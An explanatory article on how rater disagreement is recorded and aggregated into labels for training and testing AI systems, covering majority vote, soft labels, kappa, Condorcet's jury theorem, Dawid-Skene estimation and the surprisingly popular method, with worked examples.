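# Majority-vote labels and rater disagreement: when to settle on one answer and when to keep the split

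## What happens to a label when raters disagree?

Developers train and test many AI systems on human judgements. A person called a rater judges an item, such as an image, a comment or an AI answer, and picks a label for it, such as cat or dog, polite or rude, harmful or safe. Because one rater may make a mistake, developers often give the same item to several raters, who often disagree. Some developers then settle on one label by counting votes or asking a senior colleague to decide. Others record the disagreement with the item. The choice affects what a system learns and which systems score well in tests.

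In an invented example, a user asks an AI system for a quick way to lose weight before a wedding. The system lays out a five-day water fast and adds that anyone with a health condition should see a doctor first. Of five raters, Ana, Ben and Carla mark the answer harmful, while Dev and Eva mark it safe.

### Four ways to record a 3 to 2 split

The most common rule is the majority vote, which records the answer that most raters gave. For the fasting plan, the dataset then holds only the word "harmful". Researchers call a single answer like this, with no record of how the raters split, a hard label. It omits the margin, so the fasting plan looks the same as an answer that all five raters called harmful. It also omits the raters' names, so no one can notice that Dev and Eva dissent together on every question about diet. Most pipelines reduce the ratings to hard labels before training starts,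 as *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) points out, even though the model being trained outputs probabilities.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, applied the rule on a large scale. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They gathered five labels for each of about 57,000 sentence pairs, including one from the person who had written the second sentence, and recorded any answer with at least three votes. All five labels matched for 58.3% of the pairs. Two of their printed examples are labelled "neutral", one after a 4-1 vote and the other after a 3-1-1 vote. About 2% of pairs had no answer with three votes. Bowman and colleagues left these out of their experiments, so the most contested items did not affect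 the results.

Under adjudication, the raters discuss the case until they agree, or a further rater, usually a senior one, rules on it. If a senior rater decides that the doctor's warning satisfies the written policy, the dataset records "safe", although three of the five raters chose the opposite. Adjudication adds a second look by someone with more time or knowledge, which a vote count doesn't provide. But the final label, like a majority label, omits the original votes, and it also doesn't show that one person made the decision. If the five raters talk it through instead, a unanimous label doesn't show whether Dev changed his mind or merely gave way.

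When one person settles disagreements between raters, that person's decisions can greatly affect the results. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms, two raters judged each of 525 AI answers and disagreed on 143 of them. A fifth rater called 57 of the disputed answers harmful and 86 safe. The harm rate was 17.5% among the undisputed answers and 23.6% across all answers after these decisions. Those figures imply about 124 harmful verdicts in total, nearly half of them decided by the fifth rater. Dropping the disputed answers would have lowered the harm rate, since they were judged harmful more than twice as often as the rest. Researchers who adjudicate therefore do well to measure agreement on the independent labels first, as *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) did before a third expert settled the disagreements.

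A soft label gives a probability for each possible answer, usually the share of raters who chose it. The fasting plan gets 0.6 for harmful and 0.4 for safe. This records how close the vote was, but not who voted which way or how many raters there were, since 60 votes out of 100 also make 0.6. The number of raters affects how precise the share is. If the raters are treated as a random sample from a larger population, the standard error of that 0.6 is about 0.22 with five raters and 0.05 with a hundred. The soft label also doesn't show whether all five raters wavered, or whether three were certain of harm and two were just as certain of safety.

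Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, give an example of how much a small panel's majority can differ from a larger panel's. The first sentence describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the second states that she is listening to music. Three of the five original raters said that the second follows from the first. Of 100 new raters, 93 chose "neutral" and only 7 agreed with the old majority. A soft label would have given "follows" a probability of 0.6 based on the first panel and 0.07 based on the second.

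The fullest of the four records is a table with one row per judgement, giving the rater, the item and the answer. Anyone can compute the majority or soft label from this table later, but neither label contains enough information to rebuild it. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, run a competition for systems that learn from disagreement and release each item with the individual answers and rater identifiers beside the hard and soft labels. *DICES Dataset* (2023) keeps each rater's ratings of AI conversations separately. Of 36,400 overall safety ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A two-option form would have forced the unsure raters to choose "safe" or "unsafe". Even a table omits anything the raters weren't asked, such as Carla's reasons, how sure she was, and whether she would answer the same next week. Somebody also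 still has to decide whether the system may give that answer.

### Where the labels go

Some labels train a classifier, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers before users see them. Others train a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score AI answers, and those scores guide the training of a language model. Labels also serve as a reference standard, the answers that count as correct when someone scores a finished system. Researchers often call this standard "ground truth" or "gold labels".

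Errors in a reference standard are harder to notice than errors in training data. Suppose "harmful" is the wrong label for the fasting plan and the filter trains on it. Thousands of other examples may outweigh the mistake, and if many such mistakes do spoil the filter, its score on a sound test will drop and somebody will look for the cause. If the wrong label is in the test itself, there is no further test to catch it. The test marks a filter wrong for correctly passing the fasting plan and right for blocking it, and the accuracy score doesn't reveal the error. The problem is worse when the training and test items come from the same labelled dataset, a common arrangement that *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes, because the filter can learn the raters' shared bias in training and score higher on the test for reproducing it.

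Nie and colleagues checked labels that researchers were using for scoring. They took items with the closest votes, where only three of the five original labels matched the recorded answer, and collected 100 new judgements on each. The majority changed for 24.97% of 1,514 items from the Bowman dataset and for 31.77% of 1,599 items from a later, more varied one. As a share of the full scoring sets of about 10,000 items each, the changes come to 3.8% and 5.1%, on the generous assumption that every label they did not recheck was right. The new majority may also be wrong, though a majority from a hundred screened raters is much steadier than one from five. The language models of the time were nearly perfect on items where people agreed but barely better than guessing where they did not, so a good part of what looked like model error came from items without a settled answer.

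For images, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) estimates that roughly 1 to 4% of labels have severe category errors. That error rate can exceed the gap between two leading systems and so determine which one ranks first.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. With more than two raters, one can count the pairs of raters who agree on an item. In the fasting case, Ana, Ben and Carla form three agreeing pairs and Dev and Eva form one, so 4 of the 10 possible pairs agree.

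Percent agreement flatters raters, because some agreement comes from luck. Two people who each call half of all answers harmful would match half the time by tossing coins. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this part:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own proportions of "harmful" and "safe" labels but assigned them at random. With 80% observed and 50% chance agreement, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the raters' agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and negative values are possible. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters, and Bowman and colleagues report a value of 0.70 for their five labels.

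Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare, as harm usually is. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged 1,050 AI exchanges and agreed on 92.57% of them, but kappa was only 0.664. One rater marked 161 exchanges harmful and the other marked 103, and at those rates chance alone would produce about 78% agreement. Both raters marked 93 exchanges harmful, and another 78 were marked harmful by only one, so they agreed on just over half of the 171 exchanges that either found harmful.

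When nearly every answer falls into one category, a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a study of a health-care checklist, reports one item with 97% agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.027. It is best to read percent agreement and kappa together with the number of verdicts in each category. The popular scale on which a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" is no substitute for this, since it rests on the opinion of the people who proposed it.

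### Why agreement is not correctness

Both measures compare raters with one another, not with the right answer, so high agreement shows that the raters are consistent but not that they are correct. If the instructions mislead all five raters into giving the same wrong answers, they will agree perfectly.

Most raters can make the same mistake. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examines 91 conversations on which the majority of human raters disagreed with the majority of a panel of three language models about the user's intent. It traces part of the disagreement to a misreading common among the humans. A conversation could fall under several categories of harm, but raters filed it under one, such as financial harm, and did not apply the definition of a neighbouring category, non-violent crime. The human majority was wrong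 in such cases by the written definitions. The three models, all given the same definitions, were unanimous more often than three humans. That is evidence of consistency but not necessarily of accuracy, because models with similar training may well share a blind spot.

In the dataset for *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two raters agreed on 23,787 of 27,819 labels, or 85.51%. The researchers also sent 932 of the agreed labels to adjudication because a model's independent assessment differed. This was sensible because a check triggered only by disagreement misses any error that both raters make.

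Even when all raters agree, more than one answer can be reasonable. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reused twelve sentence pairs on which five earlier raters had all agreed, as attention checks to weed out careless workers. New raters, at least ten per pair, split on these pairs too and gave legitimate explanations for their answers. Twelve pairs is a small sample, but the researchers had chosen them because the answers seemed beyond dispute.

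### Two assumptions about disagreement

Whether the 3 to 2 vote on the fasting plan contains a mistake depends on what one takes a label to be. On one assumption a correct answer exists and raters are noisy instruments for finding it. On the other, some questions have several defensible answers. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write both down. The first is

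Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

where Y is the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t, μⱼ is the one true answer for that item, and ε is error. The error has three parts: the difficulty of the item, which can mislead everybody; the rater's standing habits, such as strictness; and passing lapses from tiredness or distraction. If the fasting plan is in truth harmful, Dev and Eva are simply wrong, and a good procedure is one that removes their error.

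The second assumption gives each rater a truth of their own:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the reading that raters share and δᵢⱼ is a stable difference in how rater i sees item j. Dev may consistently believe that adults are entitled to this information as long as it comes with a warning. The model keeps its error terms because he can still misclick, but his vote for "safe" isn't itself an error. Some answers are still wrong under this assumption. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a painting of a bird, which a rater might reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". The five votes on the fasting plan fit either equation, so they can't show which one applies.

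The first assumption came to machine learning from psychological testing and survey research, where researchers have long treated an observed response as a true value plus error. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the true labels and each rater's reliability together. When researchers began to buy labels from online crowds, they combined several labels per item to deal with spam and careless work. This became standard practice, and Fleisig and colleagues cite papers from 2008 and 2010 as typical examples. It suits tasks with clear answers, where the few raters who disagree with a large majority were probably not paying attention. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) accepts this but argues that the same inference fails for offensive language.

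Researchers have objected to reducing disagreement to a single label for almost as long as crowdsourced datasets have existed. Leonardelli and colleagues trace the view that a single clear interpretation is only a convenient idealisation to Poesio and Artstein in 2005, and count Aroyo and Welty in 2015 among those who wanted to preserve disagreement in the data. This position is now called perspectivism. Munir, Mah and colleagues argue for it in *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025. They say that a statistical model that treats people as noisy sensors will count real differences of outlook as error, and that a project can raise its agreement score by removing the raters who dissent. Their review is a work of advocacy, and because it covers a selection of papers about annotation, it can't show how many datasets have these problems. Fleisig and colleagues, drawing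 on a 2022 survey by Barbara Plank, report that most perspectivist papers still score their models against a single aggregated label.

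## When does a majority vote cancel individual errors?

A majority vote between two answers is wrong only when more than half of the raters are wrong about the same item. If each rater makes occasional mistakes, and on different items from the others, the vote is wrong less often than a single rater. The benefit depends on how skilled the raters are and how often their mistakes coincide, and there is a benefit only if the item has a correct answer.

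### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the simplest case in 1785. His theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every rater picks the correct one with the same probability p, which is above one half. It also assumes that the votes are independent, so that Ana's mistake on an item makes a mistake by Ben no more likely. Then a larger panel is more likely to be right than a smaller one (with odd numbers of raters, to avoid ties), and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the panel grows.

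For an odd number n of raters, that probability is

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of raters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them from the panel. Take five raters who are each right with probability 0.7. Exactly three are right with probability 0.309, exactly four with probability 0.360 and all five with probability 0.168. The sum is 0.837, so the majority vote is wrong on about 16% of items, compared with 30% for a single rater.

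The gain from adding raters comes from close votes. When two raters join a panel of three, they can change the result only if the first three split 2 to 1 and both new raters side with the minority. If each rater is independently right with probability p = 0.7, the new raters correct a wrong majority in 9.3% of cases and overturn a right one in 4.0%, so the panel's accuracy rises by 5.3 percentage points, from 0.784 to 0.837.

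When each rater's chance of being right, p, is below one half, the same arithmetic makes a majority vote less accurate than a single rater. If a confusing instruction lowers p to 0.4, five raters produce a correct majority with probability 0.317, and a larger panel does worse. Voting changes accuracy little when p is close to one half. At p = 0.55, five raters produce a correct majority with probability 0.593. A developer who can't tell whether p is 0.55 or 0.45 on some kind of question therefore doesn't know whether extra raters will help.

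### Raters who make the same mistakes

The assumption most likely to fail is that raters make mistakes independently. Raters read the same instructions, often come from similar backgrounds, and make mistakes on the same badly worded items. The error correlation r measures how much two raters' mistakes overlap. It is 0 if their mistakes coincide no more often than by chance, and 1 if they make mistakes on exactly the same items.

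Statisticians turn r into an effective number of raters by asking how many independent raters would give an equally steady average. Let v be the variance of one rater's error. The average of n independent errors has variance v/n. If the errors have an average correlation r, the variance is larger, v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. Setting this equal to v divided by the effective number, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) does, gives

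effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five raters and r = 0.3, the result is 5/2.2, or about 2.3. A hundred raters give about 3.26, and adding more cannot raise the result above 1/r, which is about 3.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this ceiling by assuming that every pair of raters has the same correlation, so the ceiling applies to hiring more raters of the same sort. Raters with different training might lower r and raise the ceiling.

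Estimating r requires separating shared errors from shared correct answers. Two perfect raters always vote alike but share no errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which examines repeated judgements by language models, therefore computes the correlation separately for items with the same true answer. When the researchers pooled all the items, two of the models' judgements appeared much more strongly correlated than the rest, but the difference vanished once they separated the items by true answer.

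Some of the clearest measurements of shared error come from language models that judge items in place of people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 sentence pairs, each of which already had 100 human labels collected by Nie and colleagues, and used the human majority as the answer key. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote matched the key on 72.0% of items. With independent errors it would have matched on about 94%, assuming the same individual error rates and allowing for some items being harder than others.

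Part of that gap may not be error. Nie and colleagues picked closely contested items, so a model that disagrees with the human majority may still have a defensible answer. The figures also don't carry over directly to people. On the study's three datasets, Kohli estimates between 4.03 and 5.79 effective votes for human raters, compared with 2.18 to 2.48 for the models, which suggests that people's mistakes overlap less.

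### What the effective number leaves open

The effective number describes how much the average of the votes varies, whereas the majority vote depends on which side of one half that average falls. Two panels with the same p and the same r can therefore differ widely in accuracy, so an effective number of 2.3 doesn't mean that a panel is as accurate as two or three independent raters.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* gives a simple case in which all the raters copy one common vote with probability r and otherwise vote independently, so every pair has correlation r. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.3, five raters reach an accuracy of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.837 = 0.796. With very many raters, the majority is almost certain to be right when they vote independently, so the overall accuracy approaches 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.91. This is well above the 0.837 of five independent raters, even though the effective number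 never passes 3.3.

The same correlation can also come from hard items. If each rater is right with probability 0.91 on 59% of items and 0.4 on the other 41%, the average is still 0.7 and r is still 0.3. But adding raters eventually makes the majority vote less accurate, because a large panel gets nearly every hard item wrong.

| Source of the raters' errors | Majority of five is right | Majority of very many is right |
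|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, r = 0 | 0.837 | approaches 1 |
| Copying on some items, r = 0.3 | 0.796 | approaches 0.91 |
| Hard items that mislead most raters, r = 0.3 | 0.715 | approaches 0.59 |

Real panels diverge in the same way. Kohli's best single model equalled or beat the full panel on every dataset. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations beat every one of its members, even though their average correlation of 0.36 reduced them to about 2.6 effective votes. Pairs of configurations from related models had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for unrelated models, so another prompt for the same model family added less than a model from a new family.

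The effective number also changes with the quantity that researchers want to estimate. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models judge items from the Nie collection. The 32 were worth about two votes when scored as right or wrong against a single answer, but the same panels were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 human raters when used to reproduce the full split of human opinion. Li and colleagues also found that, in small panels made up of the most accurate models, replacing at most two members with individually weaker models raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The replaced models had largely duplicated one another.

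### Giving better raters more weight

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that all raters are equally skilled. Suppose instead that Dev and Eva, who marked the fasting plan safe, are right 90% of the time, while Ana, Ben and Carla, who marked it harmful, are right 60% of the time. Suppose also that safe and harmful answers are equally common and that the five raters make errors independently.

If the plan is safe, Dev and Eva are right and the other three are wrong, which has probability 0.9² × 0.4³ = 0.05184. If it is harmful, the probability of the same votes is 0.1² × 0.6³ = 0.00216. The first probability is 24 times the second, so the odds are 24 to 1 that the plan is safe, although the majority called it harmful.

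In the same calculation, a rater who is right with probability p multiplies the odds for the chosen answer by p/(1 − p), which is 9 for Dev and 1.5 for Ana, so it takes six raters like Ana to outweigh one like Dev. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote, in which each rater has weight log(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote for "safe" counts as evidence of harm.

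A plain majority of these five would be right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than asking Dev alone. The weighted vote, which follows Dev and Eva whenever they agree and otherwise lets the other three decide, would be right 92.7% of the time. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) traces the optimal rule for known error rates to Nitzan and Paroush in 1982. In practice, the developer isn't given those rates.

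### Estimating skill without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them from the votes alone. Their problem came from medicine, where the people who compile a patient's record make errors and the true facts may be unavailable. Their method alternates between guessing the labels and guessing the raters' skill:

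1. Give each item a first guess, usually its share of votes. The fasting plan starts as 60% likely to be harmful.
2. Treat those guesses as if they were the truth, and estimate from them how often each answer occurs and how each rater responds to it. Of the items that are probably harmful, how many did Ana call harmful? Of the items that are probably safe, how many did she call safe? An uncertain item counts partly towards each group.
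3. Work out each label afresh. Start from how common each answer is, and multiply by the probability of each rater's vote if that answer were true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 2 produces a table for each rater instead of a single accuracy score, which matters when a rater errs mostly in one direction. Suppose Ben catches 95% of harmful answers but also marks 40% of safe ones as harmful. His "harmful" vote multiplies the odds of harm by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. His "safe" vote multiplies the odds of safety by 0.60/0.05, or 12. A single accuracy score would give the two votes equal weight.

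The method still assumes that Ben is equally likely to err on every harmful item, however obvious or obscure. Item response models, which psychologists developed for school and ability tests, remove this assumption. In the simplest version, a curve converts the rater's ability minus the item's difficulty into the probability that the rater is right. A rater with ability 1 is right 73% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 27% of the time on one of difficulty 2.

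### Plain and weighted votes compared

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 raters (five expert, five mediocre and two mostly wrong) labelling 1,500 items, with three, five or seven votes per item. The Dawid-Skene method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a plain majority vote did. Without the two bad raters, its lead fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. These results are close to a best case for Dawid-Skene because the simulated raters erred independently, as the method assumes.

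In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on six datasets that had both labels from human raters and answers confirmed by experts. They applied each method to the votes alone, then scored its labels against the expert answers using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Besides Dawid-Skene, they tried a simpler weighted vote, which repeatedly adjusts each rater's weight by how often that rater agrees with the current consensus. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the raters' individual accuracies, in percentage points.

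| Items | Votes per item | Spread of rater accuracy | Plain majority | Weighted by agreement | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music clips, 10 genres | 4.2 | 24.4 | 0.694 | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 5.6 | 17.2 | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.915 |
| Look-alike animals, 15 kinds | 5.0 | 14.6 | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Sentence pairs, follows or not | 10.0 | 12.4 | 0.917 | 0.921 | 0.929 |
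| Photos, 10 classes, few votes | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Photos, 10 classes, many votes | 51.4 | 5.7 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Weighting helped most where the raters differed most in skill. It added 8 to 10 points on the music clips. It added nothing on the photos, where nearly all raters were about equally good, and with three votes per photo Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than a simple majority vote. Its gain on the sentence pairs was within the margin of error. Six datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with the math, since equally good raters should get equal weights and estimating a separate weight for each only adds noise.

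The simpler method probably scored higher on music because there was too little data per rater for Dawid-Skene. With ten genres, Dawid-Skene has to estimate 90 separate error rates for each rater, and the average rater had labelled only 67 clips. The animal raters had labelled about 2,600 pictures each, enough to estimate which look-alikes each person confuses, and Dawid-Skene scored higher on that dataset. The item response models that Wullschleger and colleagues tested scored highest on four of the six datasets, by small margins.

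A simple majority vote can also beat weighted methods. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which took a simple majority of eleven language models, cites three earlier studies in which majority voting beat Dawid-Skene for panels of 10 to 20 fairly capable raters. A developer with a few hundred labels from competent people loses little by counting votes. Weighting is more useful when some raters are careless or guessing. When Wullschleger and colleagues replaced the labels of up to half the animal raters with random ones, the weighted methods' lead over the simple majority grew with the number of bad raters.

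### When most raters share the error

Dawid-Skene estimates each rater's accuracy without known correct answers, from how well their votes agree with everyone else's. If most raters share a mistake, the method counts it as evidence of accuracy.

Suppose the five raters judge 100 answers. All five correctly label 60 of them, half of which are harmful and half safe. The other 40 are fasting plans that the written policy permits, but Ana, Ben and Carla have misread the policy and call every one harmful, while Dev and Eva correctly call them safe. The method starts by giving each plan a 60% probability of being harmful, because three of the five raters called it harmful. That probability rises to 85% after one round of estimating the raters' skill and updating the labels, and to 99% after two. The method now estimates that Dev and Eva miss about half of all harmful answers, so it gives less weight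 to their "safe" votes on other subjects too. A majority vote would have given the same wrong labels, but the original 3 to 2 split would at least have shown that the labels were in doubt.

No calculation on these votes alone could fix this, because the votes would be identical if Ana, Ben and Carla had read the policy correctly. Wullschleger and colleagues describe an extreme form of the problem in item response models, where swapping every label and reversing every rater's ability leaves the model fitting the data exactly as well as before. They start from the majority vote to steer the calculation towards the sensible solution, which works only if most of the labels are right. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, add that methods descended from Dawid-Skene break down when raters' error rates change from task to task.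 A rater who is excellent on diet and poor on finance gets one table of blended error rates, which is accurate for neither topic.

Giving some judges more weight than others can't produce an answer that none of them gave. Kohli tested how much weighting could make up for shared errors among language models. Dawid-Skene and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had with independent errors, even when the methods could use the correct answers to set the weights.

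The same mechanism penalises raters who dissent for good reason. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that estimates of ability may be biased against people with valid minority views. If Dev's view of diet advice is a legitimate difference of opinion rather than an error, his estimated skill is low only because he is outnumbered.

The usual remedy is to include items whose answers have been established independently and count each rater's errors on them. With fifty such items, the estimated accuracy of a rater who is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The items also need to cover subjects on which the raters might share a mistake. If they were all insults and threats, all five raters would score well and the misreading about fasting plans would go undiscovered.

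## When is the outvoted minority right, and can it be found?

Dev and Eva read the policy on fasting plans correctly but lost every vote on those plans. A developer who knows only the raters' average accuracy can't rule out that there are many more cases like this, because the average can be good even when most raters are wrong about a particular group of items.

### How a good average hides bad items

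Suppose raters err independently on each item, and are right 77.5% of the time on four fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the remaining fifth. Their average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.775 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.70. If they were right 70% of the time on every item, then by Condorcet's theorem the majority of a large enough panel would almost never be wrong. In the mixed batch, the theorem applies to each group of items separately, and on the hard fifth, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

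| Raters voting | Right on the easier four fifths | Right on the hard fifth | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 92.1% | 31.7% | 80.0% |
| 15 | 99.1% | 21.3% | 83.5% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 0% | approaches 80% |

A panel of five raters is right on about 80% of items, and so is a very large panel. Accuracy peaks in between, at 15 raters. Going from five raters to 15 raises overall accuracy but lowers accuracy on the hard items by a third. Measuring the correlation between two raters' errors across the whole batch would give a developer little warning of this, because it is only about 0.11.

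*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves the general rule for votes among randomly drawn variants of a language model. As the number of independent voters grows, the vote converges on the most frequent answer, so it is right on an item only if that answer is right. With two possible answers, K voters and a gap of γ between the answers' expected shares, the vote returns the more frequent answer with probability at least 1 − e^(−Kγ²/2). On the hard items the gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a majority vote of 200 raters would be wrong at least 98% of the time.

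*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* reports that the performance of real crowds also varies from question to question, although crowds do considerably better than individuals over a full set of questions in a domain.

The votes don't show which items belong to the hard fifth, so a developer who wants to find the outvoted experts has to ask the raters for other information.

### Asking raters to predict the vote

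In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (*Nature*, 2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy ask each person for an answer and a prediction of what share of the others will give it. They average the predictions and choose the answer whose actual share exceeds its predicted share. This answer, which they call "surprisingly popular", need not be the most popular one.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people answer "yes" because they remember only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg often realise that most people don't.

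The paper turns this into a small model. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20 out of 21 people would vote "yes". Since it isn't, 2 out of 3 do. People know both of these shares but not which situation they are in, and before consulting their own memory they all give "yes" a probability of 7/12. They then treat their own vote as evidence and apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability:

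1. A "yes" voter now gives "yes" a probability of (7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3. The same calculation leaves a "no" voter 5/6 sure of "no".
2. The "yes" voter predicts a "yes" share of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7. The "no" voter predicts 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7.
3. Two thirds of people make the first prediction and one third make the second, so the average is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21, or about 81%.
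4. The actual "yes" share is 67%. "Yes" falls short of its prediction, so "no" wins.

*Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) gives a similar example with real data, taken from Prelec. Asked whether Seattle is the capital of Washington state, 68% of people said yes, but on average they predicted that 89% would. The method therefore gave the correct answer, "no".

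The comparison is algebraically equivalent to a weighted vote in which each person's weight is the share of people they expect to disagree with them. In the Philadelphia model, the "yes" side gets 2/3 × 1/7, or about 0.10, and the "no" side gets 1/3 × 5/7, or about 0.24. If both sides expected the same amount of disagreement, the majority would win. Prelec told MIT News, in *Better wisdom from crowds*, that people who expect to be in the minority "deserve some extra attention".

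For the fasting plan, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each expect 10% of raters to disagree with them. Dev and Eva know that the clause about warnings is easy to miss, so each expects 70% to disagree. The weights are 0.3 for "harmful" and 1.4 for "safe", so "safe" wins. If Ana, Ben and Carla instead expected 30% to disagree and Dev and Eva expected 20%, the weights would be 0.9 for "harmful" and 0.4 for "safe", and the majority's answer would stand.

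### Why votes and confidence are not enough

A more familiar remedy is to ask raters how sure they are and give confident votes more weight. In the Philadelphia model, weighting each vote by its confidence still gives "yes", by 0.44 (2/3 of votes × 2/3 confidence) to 0.28 (1/3 × 5/6). Choosing the answer whose supporters are surer on average would correctly give "no". But Prelec and colleagues construct a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, with the same votes and confidence but "yes" as the correct answer, so this rule would get it wrong.

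| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of "yes" | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| "Yes" votes if "yes" is correct | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| "Yes" votes if "no" is correct | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual "yes" votes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Average predicted "yes" votes | 17/21 (81%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

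Any formula that uses only votes and confidence must give both questions the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Better raters or more of them would not help, because the people in the model already reason perfectly and the crowd can be any size. The predictions differ between the two questions and can be used to find the right answer to each. The paper also proves more generally that any set of votes and confidence levels is compatible with any of the possible answers being correct.

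In the actual survey about Philadelphia, people on the two sides were roughly equally confident, so weighting votes by confidence still produced the majority's wrong answer.

### What the proof assumes

In the proof for two answers, people vote for an answer when their evidence favours it, and such evidence is more common when the answer is true. The correct answer therefore gets a larger share of the vote than it would if it were wrong. People who aren't sure whether it is correct predict a share between those two, so on average they underestimate the vote for the correct answer.

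This requires a very large crowd whose members get their evidence independently, start from the same background knowledge, and know how the vote would split if either answer were true. The last condition is the most demanding, because a rater would need a good idea of how often colleagues misread a clause, including one the rater may have misread too.

Some departures from the ideal do little harm. If people predict only the vote in the situation they think more likely, instead of averaging over both, the Philadelphia prediction rises to 86% and "no" still wins. If they can't predict and guess 50%, the method returns the majority answer. The economist Aurélien Baillon raised that possibility with MIT News as a practical weakness, but it leaves the developer no worse off than a plain vote.

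Dishonest predictions are a more serious problem, because a rater can help a favourite answer by pretending that hardly anyone will choose it. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the method was built for people who don't act strategically. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people by a scoring rule, the Bayesian truth serum, that rewards accurate predictions and answers that prove more common than predicted. Under the rule's assumptions, raters earn the most by being honest.

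With three or more answers, several can get more votes than predicted, so the researchers use a longer formula. It also requires that the people who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does.

### The original tests

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items from seven studies. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On items where people had stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

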